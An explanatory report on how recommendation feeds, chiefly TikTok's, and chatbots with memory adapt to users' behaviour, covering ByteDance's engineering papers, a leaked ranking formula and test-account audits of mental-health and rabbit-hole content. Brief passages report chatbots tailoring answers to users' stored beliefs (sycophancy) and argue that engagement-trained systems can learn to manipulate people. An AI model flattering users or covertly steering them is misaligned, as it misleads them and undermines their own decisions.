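# How recommendation feeds and chatbots adapt to users' behaviour and emotions in real time

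## How a system adapts to one person

Recommendation feeds and chatbots change their output according to how a person responds. A feed uses a recommender system to choose and order items for each user from a large pool. The best-known example is the For You feed, the personalised home screen of the short-video app TikTok and of X, formerly Twitter. TikTok has more than one billion monthly visitors. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or xAI's Grok runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to write replies piece by piece.

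Recommender systems are the older technology. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) trace their development in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. Early methods matched similar items. Later methods described each user and item by a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar ones lie close together. Recent models treat a person's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence.

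Recommendation feeds and chatbots can both adjust to people without asking how they feel. Public debate often conflates reacting to behaviour, estimating emotion and causing harm, although evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

### The adaptation loop

Adaptation runs in a loop. The system plays a video or prints a reply, and the user reacts by watching to the end, swiping away or typing an answer. The software records part of that reaction as a signal, updates its estimate of what this user will want or do, and uses the new estimate to choose its next action.

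*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates the loop using an estimate R(u, i, t), which is a score for user u, item i and time t. The system recommends the items with the highest scores, the user picks one or goes elsewhere, and the system retrains on the choices. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reduces the problem to a single item and a user's true interest in it, a number between 0 and 1. As a proxy for that interest, the system uses the share of relevant past recommendations that the user clicked.

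A chatbot adapts to a user by computing each reply from the whole conversation so far, including the latest message. It doesn't need a separate number for the user's interest, because the estimate is implicit in that calculation.

Engineers sort the signals into two types. An explicit signal is a deliberate statement of preference, such as a like, a follow or a press on "Not interested". An implicit signal is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of interest, such as watch time or a skip. Explicit signals are clear but scarce, since most people do not bother to rate things. Ordinary use produces far more implicit signals, but they are much noisier. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the usual examples: a click may be accidental, a purchase may be a gift, and a person who never opened an item may never have seen it.

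### Three speeds

Within a session or conversation, the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay fixed and only the input changes. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a statistical model of two million Netflix users on this principle. It uses the same parameters for everyone to turn a viewing history into a current preference state. When someone watches another film, the model adds it to their history and updates their preference state without retraining. A chatbot adapts in the same way when it stops joking after a curt reply, which is now part of its input.

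To adapt to a person across sessions, a system has to store something about them, either a profile or, in a chatbot, a memory. The advertising system in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) stores an embedding of each user's history and rewrites it whenever that user clicks an ad. It refreshes all other users' embeddings once a week. In the common design for chatbot memory, described in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the service stores short statements about the user ("is vegetarian") as text and inserts them into later conversations, without changing the model itself.

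ChatGPT's memory has moved from explicit towards implicit signals. When OpenAI launched it in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn memories from past chats without any request, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of an expanded version. Users can correct or delete stored memories, but deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

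Stored text can also skew replies. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 language models on questions that called for a neutral answer, with the user's beliefs or identity stored in memory. The median model failed in 97% of these cases by tailoring its answer to the user. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree or flatter at the cost of accuracy. On a second set, which tested whether models brought irrelevant memories into their answers, the median failure rate was 53%. The team had searched for cases that other models failed, so the figures show that the weakness is widespread among models but don't measure how often ordinary users encounter it.

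Retraining is the kind of adaptation that affects all users, because it changes the model's parameters. One person's behaviour can therefore alter what strangers see. Some companies retrain in occasional batches, while others use online training, which updates the model continuously from new data. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a system that cut the time for an update from over 20 minutes to under a second. When updates are that fast, speed no longer shows which kind of adaptation is happening, so it is safer to check whether the input, the stored profile or the parameters have changed. Chatbot companies also retrain on user data. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on.

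### An illustration with watch time

The following arithmetic is an illustration and not any company's formula. Let s be a feed's estimate, between 0 and 1, of one user's interest in a topic, and let w be the share of a video on that topic that the user watches. After each video the system replaces s with

s + 0.2(w − s).

If s starts at 0.10, three videos watched to the end (w = 1) raise the estimate to 0.28, then 0.42, then 0.54. An immediate skip (w = 0) then lowers it to 0.43. The factor 0.2 sets how quickly old evidence fades, because the newest video gets a fifth of the weight and everything earlier shares the rest. If a user always watched half of each such video, s would settle at 0.5.

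Even in this toy model, a user needs more actions to reverse a change than to cause it. Three full views raised s from 0.10 to 0.54, but it would take eight skips in a row to bring it back below 0.10, and a user can only skip items that the feed keeps showing.

The value w does not record why the person watched. It is 1 whether someone stares at a video in distress or enjoys it, and the estimate rises by the same amount in both cases.

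A feed can therefore respond to behaviour that goes with an emotion without estimating the emotion. If lonely people linger on videos about break-ups, a system that predicts lingering will show them more, without needing a variable for loneliness. The predictions TikTok lists for its feed are all about behaviour: finishing, skipping, sharing, following and tapping the soundtrack. Emotion recognition software, by contrast, estimates a person's state from their voice, face, body signals or text. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) recounts a 2017 Australian newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about working out, from posts, pictures and activity, when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at teenagers.

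People often tell chatbots how they feel. A language model can answer a sad message with comfort just because comforting words tend to follow such messages in its training text, without any component that labels the mood. So a kinder reply to a sad user is poor evidence that the product contains an emotion detector.

### What users gain, and what engagement leaves out

Personalisation helps people choose from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through in full. Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that showing everyone the same popularity ranking would cut engagement (here, how much people watch) by 12%, and that random recommendations would cut it by 16%. Aridor and colleagues used an experiment in which Netflix froze the recommender for some of 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in 2025 and kept improving it for the others. The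 group with the improving system watched for 0.37% more hours, played 1.2% more distinct titles and completed 1.3% more. These gains are small, but they came from two months of routine changes to an already mature system.

Netflix employed or paid everyone on both teams, and the teams mostly measured usage. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to put a precise figure on the value to users. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify in which personalised recommendations raised engagement but narrowed, rather than broadened, the range of content each user played.

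The benefit is easier to see in a chatbot. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for underwater flash photography. A chatbot without memory replies with a general checklist, while one with memory recommends a trigger that fits the camera, housing and flash the diver already owns. Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok*, a review for parents, warns of misinformation and overuse but also finds that the feed can support learning, exploration and mental health.

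More engagement may leave people worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty crisp bowl and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self continues to the next one, whatever the user would prefer on reflection. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides whether to continue. After each item there is also a probability 1 − q that the forward-looking self has had enough and gets nothing more from the session.

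Suppose, using invented numbers, that each wanted item is worth 2 to the forward-looking self and the time spent on any item is worth 1. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, an average session has six items, five wanted and one not, for a net gain of 4. Content that satisfies for longer, raising q to 0.875, stretches the session to nine items and the gain to 7. Content that is harder to put down, raising p to 0.8 instead, also produces nine items, but the gain drops to 1. The platform sees the same increase in session length in both cases, so it can make users worse off even though the model assumes it wants only to make them happy. If p goes above five sixths, the gain turns negative and the user does best to quit altogether, which is how the model explains why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Better measurement would help, but *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022)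 lists long-term well-being, over months or years, as a major open problem for the field.

### Autonomy and manipulation

The forward-looking self in that model comes close to what philosophers call autonomy, the ability to form and act on preferences one would endorse on reflection, without hidden steering. For Susser and colleagues, an autonomous person must be competent to think through a choice and act on it, and the goals behind the choice must be authentically their own.

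On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a decision by exploiting a weakness in how the target decides. By contrast, persuasion openly offers reasons, and coercion openly removes alternatives. A doctor's advertisement on a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone, but a psychiatrist's advertisement would if it appeared only to people whom software flags as possibly depressed, at the hours when they feel worst. They hold that manipulation does harm even when it leaves the target better off, because it damages the target's decision-making. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user.

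The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation does not have to be secret. A father who tells his daughter he will be sick with fear if she travels to New York is manipulating her openly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator does not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. He later renamed this view indifference. A feed that ranks by predicted watch time easily fits this description, but the description may be too broad, since a thriller writer also picks whatever keeps people reading.

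Intention is the harder requirement to apply to software. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system can learn to manipulate even if no designer wanted it to. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, but it may never act on that incentive if it has too little data, training or capacity. A recommender trained for engagement might steer viewers into a long series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it. Systems that optimise over many steps have more opportunity to do this than systems that optimise only for the next click.

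Showing that a system manipulated a user would not prove that she lost autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) imagine an app that prompts its user to question every habit and convention. She reflects, agrees, drops old friends and trains for a triathlon. The app seems to have manipulated her, yet she endorses every step. They conclude that loss of autonomy needs empirical testing, which is a sounder way to judge any particular feed or chatbot than inferring it from manipulation.

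### Exposure, distress and clinical harm

Claims about mental health cover three outcomes that require different evidence. Exposure is what the product showed someone, which researchers can measure with logs or test accounts. Distress is how the person felt, which researchers have to ask about. To establish clinical harm, such as self-injury or a depressive illness, researchers need to follow people over time and compare them with similar people who did not have the same exposure.

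*How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* is a 2024 survey of 3,549 people. Just over half had seen such content. Exposure worsened the mood of most of those who had, and a minority reported harming themselves as a result. Many respondents, especially young people, also used social media to look for support.

Another survey, *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, drew mostly on people who had already self-harmed, so its rates do not apply to the general public. About 83% of respondents had seen self-harm content without searching for it. About 35% said that seeing or sharing it worsened their mood, while 53% said the effect depended on their emotions at the time. The same video can affect a person differently on different days, and watch time alone would not show the difference.

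Both surveys rely on people's own accounts of cause and effect. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard (2026) note in *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* that most research on exposure to these websites captures a single moment. They instead followed young Americans for a year. This can show whether exposure came before the harm, but people already in difficulty may also be more likely to keep coming across such sites.

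## How TikTok's For You feed learns from watching

TikTok gets a reaction to every video it shows. The app plays one video at a time and repeats it until the user swipes to the next. Users can't skip a video without seeing at least a little of it, so even an instant swipe is an implicit signal (*SILC*, 2026). The app then reports whether the user watched the video, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026).

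TikTok lists finishing, skipping, sharing and following among the actions it predicts. The app also explains individual recommendations, but an audit cited in *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found a significant number of these explanations illogical. In outside tests reported in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), feeds became personalised even for test accounts that did nothing but watch some videos for longer than others.

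Most of what outsiders know about how the feed works comes from one leaked document and from engineering papers by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. The papers mostly describe other ByteDance products, so applying them to TikTok takes some inference.

### Monolith: learning within minutes

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how ByteDance turns a user's action into an updated model. Monolith is a recommender system designed for online training. The only product the paper names as using it is BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses. The paper mentions short-video ranking as a use for such systems but never mentions TikTok. TikTok may well have run on something similar in 2022, but the paper, now four years old, doesn't establish that.

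Monolith gives every user and every item its own embedding. Many systems save memory by hashing, which uses a formula to map a huge range of ID numbers to a smaller set of slots. Some IDs then collide in the same slot, and the system learns a single embedding for two users who may have nothing in common. Monolith avoids this with cuckoo hashing, which keeps two tables and gives each ID one possible slot in each. If a new ID's slot is taken, the ID already there moves to its slot in the other table, which may displace another ID, and so on until every ID has a place. In a test on 25 million film ratings, Liu and colleagues used hashing that made about 8% of user IDs and 3% of film IDs collide. The model with collisions predicted less accurately throughout than the one without them.

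A table with an entry for every ID would soon fill the available memory, so Monolith adds an ID only after it has appeared a minimum number of times. An ID that has appeared only a few times provides too little data to learn from. Monolith also deletes entries after a period of inactivity, for example when a user has left or a video is out of date. Engineers set both thresholds separately for each model or table.

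The system then produces training examples. When it shows someone a video, it records the data it had about the user and the video at that moment. The user's action arrives later in a separate stream, and a program called the joiner matches the two using a unique key for each request. Some actions arrive very late, such as a purchase made days after the person saw the item, so the joiner keeps recent records in memory and moves older ones to disk.

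Most of the resulting examples are negative: the system showed something and the user did not click, like or buy. To stop these from swamping the positive examples, Monolith trains on only a sample of the negatives. The model then overestimates how often people respond, so the system corrects each prediction before using it. If r is the share of negatives that it keeps, the standard correction is

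corrected log-odds = learned log-odds + log r.

Suppose one person likes a video for every 100 who do not, and the system keeps only a tenth of the negative examples for training. The odds of a like in the training data are then 1 to 10, so the model predicts about a 9% chance of a like. Multiplying the predicted odds by a tenth restores the true odds of 1 to 100, or about a 1% chance.

Finally, updates to the model have to reach the machines that serve recommendations, which are separate from the ones that train it. The models are usually several terabytes, too large to copy in full every few minutes. Monolith copies only the embeddings that have changed, about once a minute. Liu and colleagues give the example of 100,000 changed embeddings, each with 1,024 numbers, which come to about 400 megabytes. The rest of the network changes more slowly, so the system copies it once a day, when traffic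 is lowest.

A single view can change the live embeddings of both the viewer and the video within minutes, and the video's new embedding also affects what the system recommends to other users. According to *Monolith*'s public code release, real-time training catches "the latest hotspots" and helps users find new interests quickly.

### How much faster updates help

Liu and colleagues tested how much frequent updates help, using a public dataset of ad clicks from the company Criteo. They trained a model on five days of data, then simulated the next two days with one version that kept learning and one that did not. They compared the two using AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one, which would be 50% for guessing.

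| Time between updates | AUC with online training | AUC with batch training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours gained 0.24 percentage points over not updating. Shortening the interval to an hour added another 0.12, but shortening it to half an hour added only 0.02. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but the returns diminish sharply and these figures don't cover intervals under 30 minutes. Frequent updates may help short video more than advertising, since new clips and trends appear all the time, but the paper doesn't include a test of this.

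The gain was much larger in a live experiment on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, where online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over seven days compared with batch training. The paper doesn't state how out of date the batch model was, so it is hard to tell how much of this gain depended on updating every minute rather than every few hours.

The team also found that the system could lose some recent learning with almost no loss of quality. It backs up the training machines only once a day, so a machine that fails loses up to a day of learning. In the team's worked example, 15 million daily users are spread over 1,000 machines and one machine fails every ten days. Each failure loses a day's feedback from 15,000 people.

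### The 2021 scoring formula

Monolith keeps predictions fresh, but a feed also has to decide how much a probable like matters compared with a probable minute of watching. A document that leaked in 2021 shows how TikTok explained this to its employees. Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, an article for The New York Times that December, reported that it listed four goals: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. Gizmodo reproduced the formula for the ranking score, the number by which the feed orders candidate videos:

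Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

The news reports do not define the letters. Each P seems to be the predicted probability that this user will take an action, E the expected play time, and each V the value TikTok places on that outcome. Gizmodo instead took the terms to be a video's total likes and comments and its length, which fits less well because those totals are the same for every viewer and could not personalise a feed.

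The numbers below are invented. They compare a comic sketch with an upsetting confession, which fewer people would like but most would watch for longer.

| Term | Meaning | Value (V) | Sketch | Confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plike | chance of a like | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Pcomment | chance of a comment | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Eplaytime | expected seconds of play | 0.1 per second | 12 | 24 |
| Pplay | chance of playing it at all | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
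| Score | | | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The confession wins entirely because of its play time. If TikTok halved the value of a second of play time to 0.05, the sketch would win by 2.6 to 2.5, although nothing about the user had changed. A user who swipes away from confessions lowers their predicted play time for them, but only TikTok can change how much each second counts.

The reports do not give the real values in TikTok's equation, which the document called "highly simplified". TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* described the system as prioritising retention and time spent. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the Times, called the approach "traditional stuff", as FlowingData (2021) reported. He attributed TikTok's advantage to the amount of data it has, its highly engaged users and their willingness to let software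 choose what they watch.

The formula, like Monolith, is now dated, and TikTok may have changed both its terms and its values since 2021. ByteDance still uses the general method of combining several predictions. Its engineers wrote in 2025 that the final score for a short video may combine several objectives, such as finishing and clicking.

### Longer histories and larger models

ByteDance's more recent papers are mainly about Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. They describe how the ranking model has grown and now uses much more of each user's history.

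*RankMixer* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking model that serves all traffic on Douyin's main feed. It has about 1.1 billion parameters, up from 16 million in its predecessor, but takes no longer to respond, about 14 milliseconds, because it uses the hardware far more efficiently. It draws on more than 300 features, including user and video IDs, counts and viewing histories. The researchers evaluate it on two outcomes, whether a user finished a video and whether they quickly slid to the next one.

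In an eight-month experiment, the larger model raised time spent in the app by 1.08% and the number of days people used it by 0.29%. The effect was strongest among people who had used Douyin least, whose time in the app rose by 3.64% and days of use by 1.74%.

Long histories are hard to process, so earlier systems typically searched a user's past for a hundred or so items resembling the candidate video and ignored the rest. In *LONGER*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that can read up to 10,000 past actions and tested it on Douyin's advertising and shopping services. When the model had to focus on 100 actions, the latest 100 gave better predictions than 100 spread evenly over the history.

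In *Make It Long, Keep It Fast*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) brought histories of the same length to Douyin's main feed. Each entry in the history records a video and what the user did with it. For each candidate video, the model weights every past entry by its relevance to that candidate. It then combines the weighted entries and uses the result, along with other information about the user and the video, to estimate the probability that the user will finish watching. If the candidate is about sailing knots, an old video on boat repair that the user watched to the end might count for more than yesterday's dance clips.

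The model saves computing power by comparing the candidate with each past video, but not the past videos with one another. When the history grows from 500 entries to 10,000, the computation grows in proportion, about twentyfold. It would grow about 114-fold in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models.

As in the Netflix model, a new action can affect the next prediction without retraining, as soon as the system adds it to the history. This would explain a feed that shifts within a few swipes more directly than Monolith's updates do. However, Guan and colleagues do not report how quickly Douyin adds each action, and they mention TikTok only as another example of short-video recommendation.

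In a month-long experiment, the long histories increased the number of videos that people finished by 3.3% and their time in the app by 0.9%. Users also saw 1.6% more categories of content on average. This suggests that better prediction doesn't have to narrow a feed, though some users' feeds could have narrowed even as the average rose. Neither the paper on this experiment nor the RankMixer paper reports whether people were glad to spend the extra time, which can't be inferred from longer sessions alone.

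*TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor to RankMixer, with 7 billion parameters in live use and 15 billion in offline tests. The published results cover advertising, shopping and live streaming, where it raised revenue by 1.4%, but not the main video feed.

### The US version of the algorithm

In the United States, the algorithm has also changed hands, at least in part. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal to move parts of TikTok's American business into a joint venture, TikTok USDS, after the US government demanded that it sell the app or face a ban. According to Fortune (2026), the venture stores American users' data on servers run by the software company Oracle, reviews the app's code and sets the moderation rules. ByteDance remains the venture's largest single shareholder, with 19.9%.

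In a statement published by Silver Lake, one of its investors, the venture also pledged to "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US user data and keep it in Oracle's American cloud. Retraining could leave the model's design unchanged while it learned new parameters from Americans' behaviour alone. Its predictions might then change while the values in the ranking score stayed the same. The announcements do not mention those values. An internal memo from December 2025, reported by Fortune (2025), promised American users "the same experience as today".

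It is also uncertain who owns the algorithm. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) found the January announcement unclear on this point. Four months after the deal, Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the venture had released little further information about the retraining, such as a timeline or status update. Mike Masnick noted on Techdirt in July 2026 that users never had to move to a new app. The public record therefore shows a commitment to retrain the algorithm, but not whether the American feed now learns differently from the one it replaced.

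### Does TikTok label users' moods?

Neither the leaked document, as journalists reported it, nor any of the five ByteDance papers describes a label for a user's mood. The closest thing is a mention of people's "tendencies toward boredom" in Inverse's report on the leak, *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is to keep you addicted*. That phrase concerns how people in general respond to a feed, and does not show that TikTok estimates how bored a particular person is.

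This is weak evidence that no such label exists, because Zhu and colleagues name only a few of RankMixer's 300 or more features, and TikTok may use others. But a recommender that deliberately works with mood looks different from anything in these papers. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) describes Flow Moods, a feature of the music service Deezer. The listener explicitly picks one of six moods, and can see and change that choice. Software trained on songs labelled by human curators then finds music to match.

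A feed can also follow mood without any label for it, as in the earlier example of lonely people and break-up videos. If people who feel low finish many of the same sad videos, their embeddings might become more similar. Part of an embedding could then vary with low mood even though no engineer designed it to. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has documented it on TikTok. To test it, researchers would have to ask users how they felt and compare the answers with the users' embeddings, which only the company holds.

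## What test accounts on TikTok were shown

Outsiders can't inspect TikTok's embeddings or ranking scores. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), most auditors can't see inside the system because of legal limits and a lack of cooperation from platforms. Researchers can instead open accounts, make them behave in a fixed way and record which videos TikTok shows them. They call this a sock-puppet audit because a script or a language model operates the account in place of a person. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) contrasts it with crowdsourced audits, in which human participants watch the videos.

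The main advantage of test accounts is that researchers can control their behaviour. If two groups of new accounts differ only in how long they watch videos about depression, and their feeds then diverge by more than chance would explain, the difference in viewing time must be the cause. An audit can measure what a feed shows and how it responds to signals such as viewing time, but it can't measure distress or clinical harm, because a scripted account has no mood.

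### Watching and avoiding mental-health videos

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, asked whether TikTok responds differently to users who look for help and users who express distress. They ran 30 new accounts with US internet addresses from 1 to 7 January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for "I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?" The other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Every account watched seven videos from each search, for 10 to 15 seconds each, and never searched again.

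The accounts then scrolled through 40 videos a day on the For You feed. They watched each video for about seven seconds while a language model, GPT-4o-mini, used a screenshot to judge whether it was about mental health. One group stayed another 25 seconds on mental-health videos and skipped the rest. A second group did the reverse. A third, passive group watched every video for six to eight seconds. No account liked or followed anything, so after the first day the feed's recommendations could reflect little besides watch time.

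Combining two kinds of search with three kinds of behaviour gave six conditions, each with five accounts. The 30 accounts received 8,727 videos in total. The table shows the average share of videos that the model labelled as mental-health content.

| Behaviour after the search | Searched in distress | Searched for help |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching mental-health videos | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Watched everything briefly | 20.2% | 16.3% |
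| Avoided mental-health videos | 12.6% | 10.9% |

All six groups started with similar shares on the first day. The share rose for several days and then levelled off in the feeds of accounts that kept watching. It fell sharply on the second day in the other feeds and stayed low. What an account watched affected its feed far more than how it had phrased its search.

The phrasing of the searches had more effect on the mix of videos. Among accounts that kept watching, those whose searches expressed distress were shown more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones, and the reverse was true for those whose searches asked for help. The potentially harmful videos included suicide and self-harm content, but the largest categories were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", meaning cheerful messages that dismiss real illness.

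It is unclear whether searching for help reduced the harmful content. According to the paper's appendix, 27% of all videos shown to these accounts were harmful after a distress search and 18% after a help search. For the feed alone, the figures are 42% and 43%, which show no benefit from searching for help. The two sets of figures are inconsistent, since search results made up only about 5% of the videos, too few to explain the gap.

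The labels are only moderately accurate. Jamie and colleagues checked them against one person's judgement of 100 videos, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged videos that are correct with the share of relevant videos that the model flags. The score was 77% for mental-health content and about 64% for both harmful and supportive content. The model flagged every mental-health video in the sample, but 37% of the videos it flagged were about something else. If that error rate held in every feed, the true share of mental-health videos would be about 28% for accounts that kept watching them and 7% to 8% for those that avoided them. False alarms come from off-topic videos, which the avoiding accounts saw more of, so their true share may be lower still, and the gap between the two groups would remain.

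The experiment may also understate how well determined users can avoid unwanted videos, because its accounts watched every video for at least seven seconds. That was long enough to suggest mild interest, whereas a real user can swipe away at once.

Jamie and colleagues interpret the mental-health videos that kept appearing in the avoiding and passive feeds as a lasting effect of a single day's searches. But all 30 accounts searched, so there is no way to tell how many such videos a new user would receive without searching.

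### Skipping and pressing "Not interested"

*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit by a team at Northeastern University, includes accounts that never searched. The team wanted to know how well people can get rid of a topic after showing interest in it, and chose cooking, fitness and sports betting as the topics to test.

For each of three topics (cooking, betting and fitness), an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You feed, watching on-topic videos to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed when the account had shown an interest in them, compared with 8.5% of the baseline feed. Betting videos reached the same 44.5% share, although they made up only 1.5% of the baseline feed. Fitness videos made up 38%, compared with 1.5%.

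The team then cloned the accounts by copying their history of watching and skipping onto new accounts. In a check, the feeds of four clones were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. With clones, researchers can continue one history in several different ways, which they can't do with a human user.

In a first test, skipping cooking videos reduced their share of the feed, and pressing "Not interested" reduced it much more. Each pair of cloned accounts received 400 videos in total. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the pair that kept watching it, 16% for the pair that skipped it and 4.75% for the pair that pressed "Not interested". The 4.75% share was not significantly different from that of accounts with no history of watching cooking.

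The main experiment repeated the comparison five times for each topic. Clones rejected the topic for 200 videos, either by skipping or with the button. Accounts using the button watched each on-topic video before rejecting it, so they also gave TikTok a sign of interest. The button still reduced on-topic videos significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no significant difference.

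Half of the clones then went back to watching the topic for another 200 videos, while their twins kept rejecting it. The team counted a "relapse" when the account that had gone back to watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Runs with a relapse after skipping | Runs with a relapse after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
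| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to rank the topics with confidence, but the advantage of the button appears in all three.

Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user. Someone who goes back to watching recipes probably wants more of them. For someone trying to stop gambling, a few weak moments could undo an earlier, deliberate choice. The feed would be favouring the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model over the forward-looking one.

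The button is also harder to use than the experiment suggests. Users reach it through the Share menu or with a long press, and the test accounts pressed it on every video identified as on-topic, which few people would have the patience to do. Some users say it doesn't work for them. The team doesn't dispute this, because a statistically significant reduction can still be smaller than a user expects.

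### How quickly and how far a feed narrows

A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that narrows towards one theme because the user watched earlier items on it. Holt (2026) reported in *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* that the EU accused TikTok in November 2026 of breaking EU content rules with an algorithm that creates rabbit holes.

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how soon feeds start to narrow and where the narrowing stops. In the summer of 2024 they ran 42 accounts that posed as American users interested in gaming, food or both. Most accounts watched about 3,000 videos over a week. The accounts liked and rewatched every video that matched their interest and followed its creator. They left other videos after 5% to 10% of their length.

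The feeds began to shift after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both combined. In most cases this happened within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming, 52% for food and 67% for both combined. These shares are higher than those in the two 2026 audits, perhaps because these accounts sent stronger signals for longer, although the topics and labelling methods also differed.

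Even so, at least a third of the feed stayed off topic. Baumann and colleagues also calculated how well each video predicted the next. For the gaming accounts, the chance of a gaming video was 68.4% after another gaming video and 67.0% after anything else. If s is the long-run share of gaming videos, then

s = 0.684s + 0.670(1 − s),

which gives s ≈ 0.68. Because the two probabilities are almost equal, one gaming video hardly raised the chance that another would follow. On average, these feeds behaved more like a stable mix than a spiral that tightened with every view. For food the two probabilities were further apart, at 56.0% and 49.7%.

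Variety within the feeds did fall. The larger the share of matching videos, the fewer new hashtags an account saw, with a correlation of −0.92 for gaming. Some of this is expected, because videos on the same subject tend to share hashtags. Baumann and colleagues also had no neutral accounts for comparison, because TikTok removed the ones they tried to run.

### Steering by mood and by opinion

Results for gaming and food reveal little about whether a feed can follow a user's mood. In *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025), an automated account liked videos that matched a chosen topic, a chosen sentiment or both, and skipped the rest. Each experiment ran for about 150 videos, while a comparison account only scrolled through 200.

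Test accounts could steer their feeds by topic. An account that liked pet videos received about three times as many of them as the comparison account, and one that liked sports videos received twice as many. Liking sad videos regardless of subject made no discernible difference. An account that looked for sad videos within a particular topic received 1.5 to 2 times as many matching videos as the comparison account, and up to three times as many when the topic was mental health. Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok's recommender prioritises topic over sentiment.

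Such a feed could still become sadder overall. Across all subjects, the account that liked sad cat videos received about 2.2 times as much sad content as the comparison account. This fits the earlier suggestion that a feed can follow mood without any label for it.

The test accounts' failure to steer the feed by sadness alone is weaker evidence. Le and colleagues ran only one such experiment, and they used software to judge each video's sentiment from its description and speech. Sad videos on unrelated subjects also have little else in common, so a recommender might need far more than 150 videos to find the pattern.

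Opinions produced a more uneven result. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts. In one experiment, 32 of them searched for and watched videos on one of four polarising topics, always from one side of the argument. For the next 15 days they watched matching videos in their feeds, along with any cooking videos that appeared. With eight accounts per topic, the totals were:

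| Topic | Videos on the topic in the feeds |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Accounts interested in politics were shown mostly politics. For accounts interested in the other three topics, cooking gradually took over the feed. Another 32 accounts started with an interest in both cooking and a polarising topic. Cooking crowded out almost everything else in their feeds, even after the researchers had the accounts search for the polarising topic again. An interest in a polarising topic therefore does not automatically lead to a rabbit hole.

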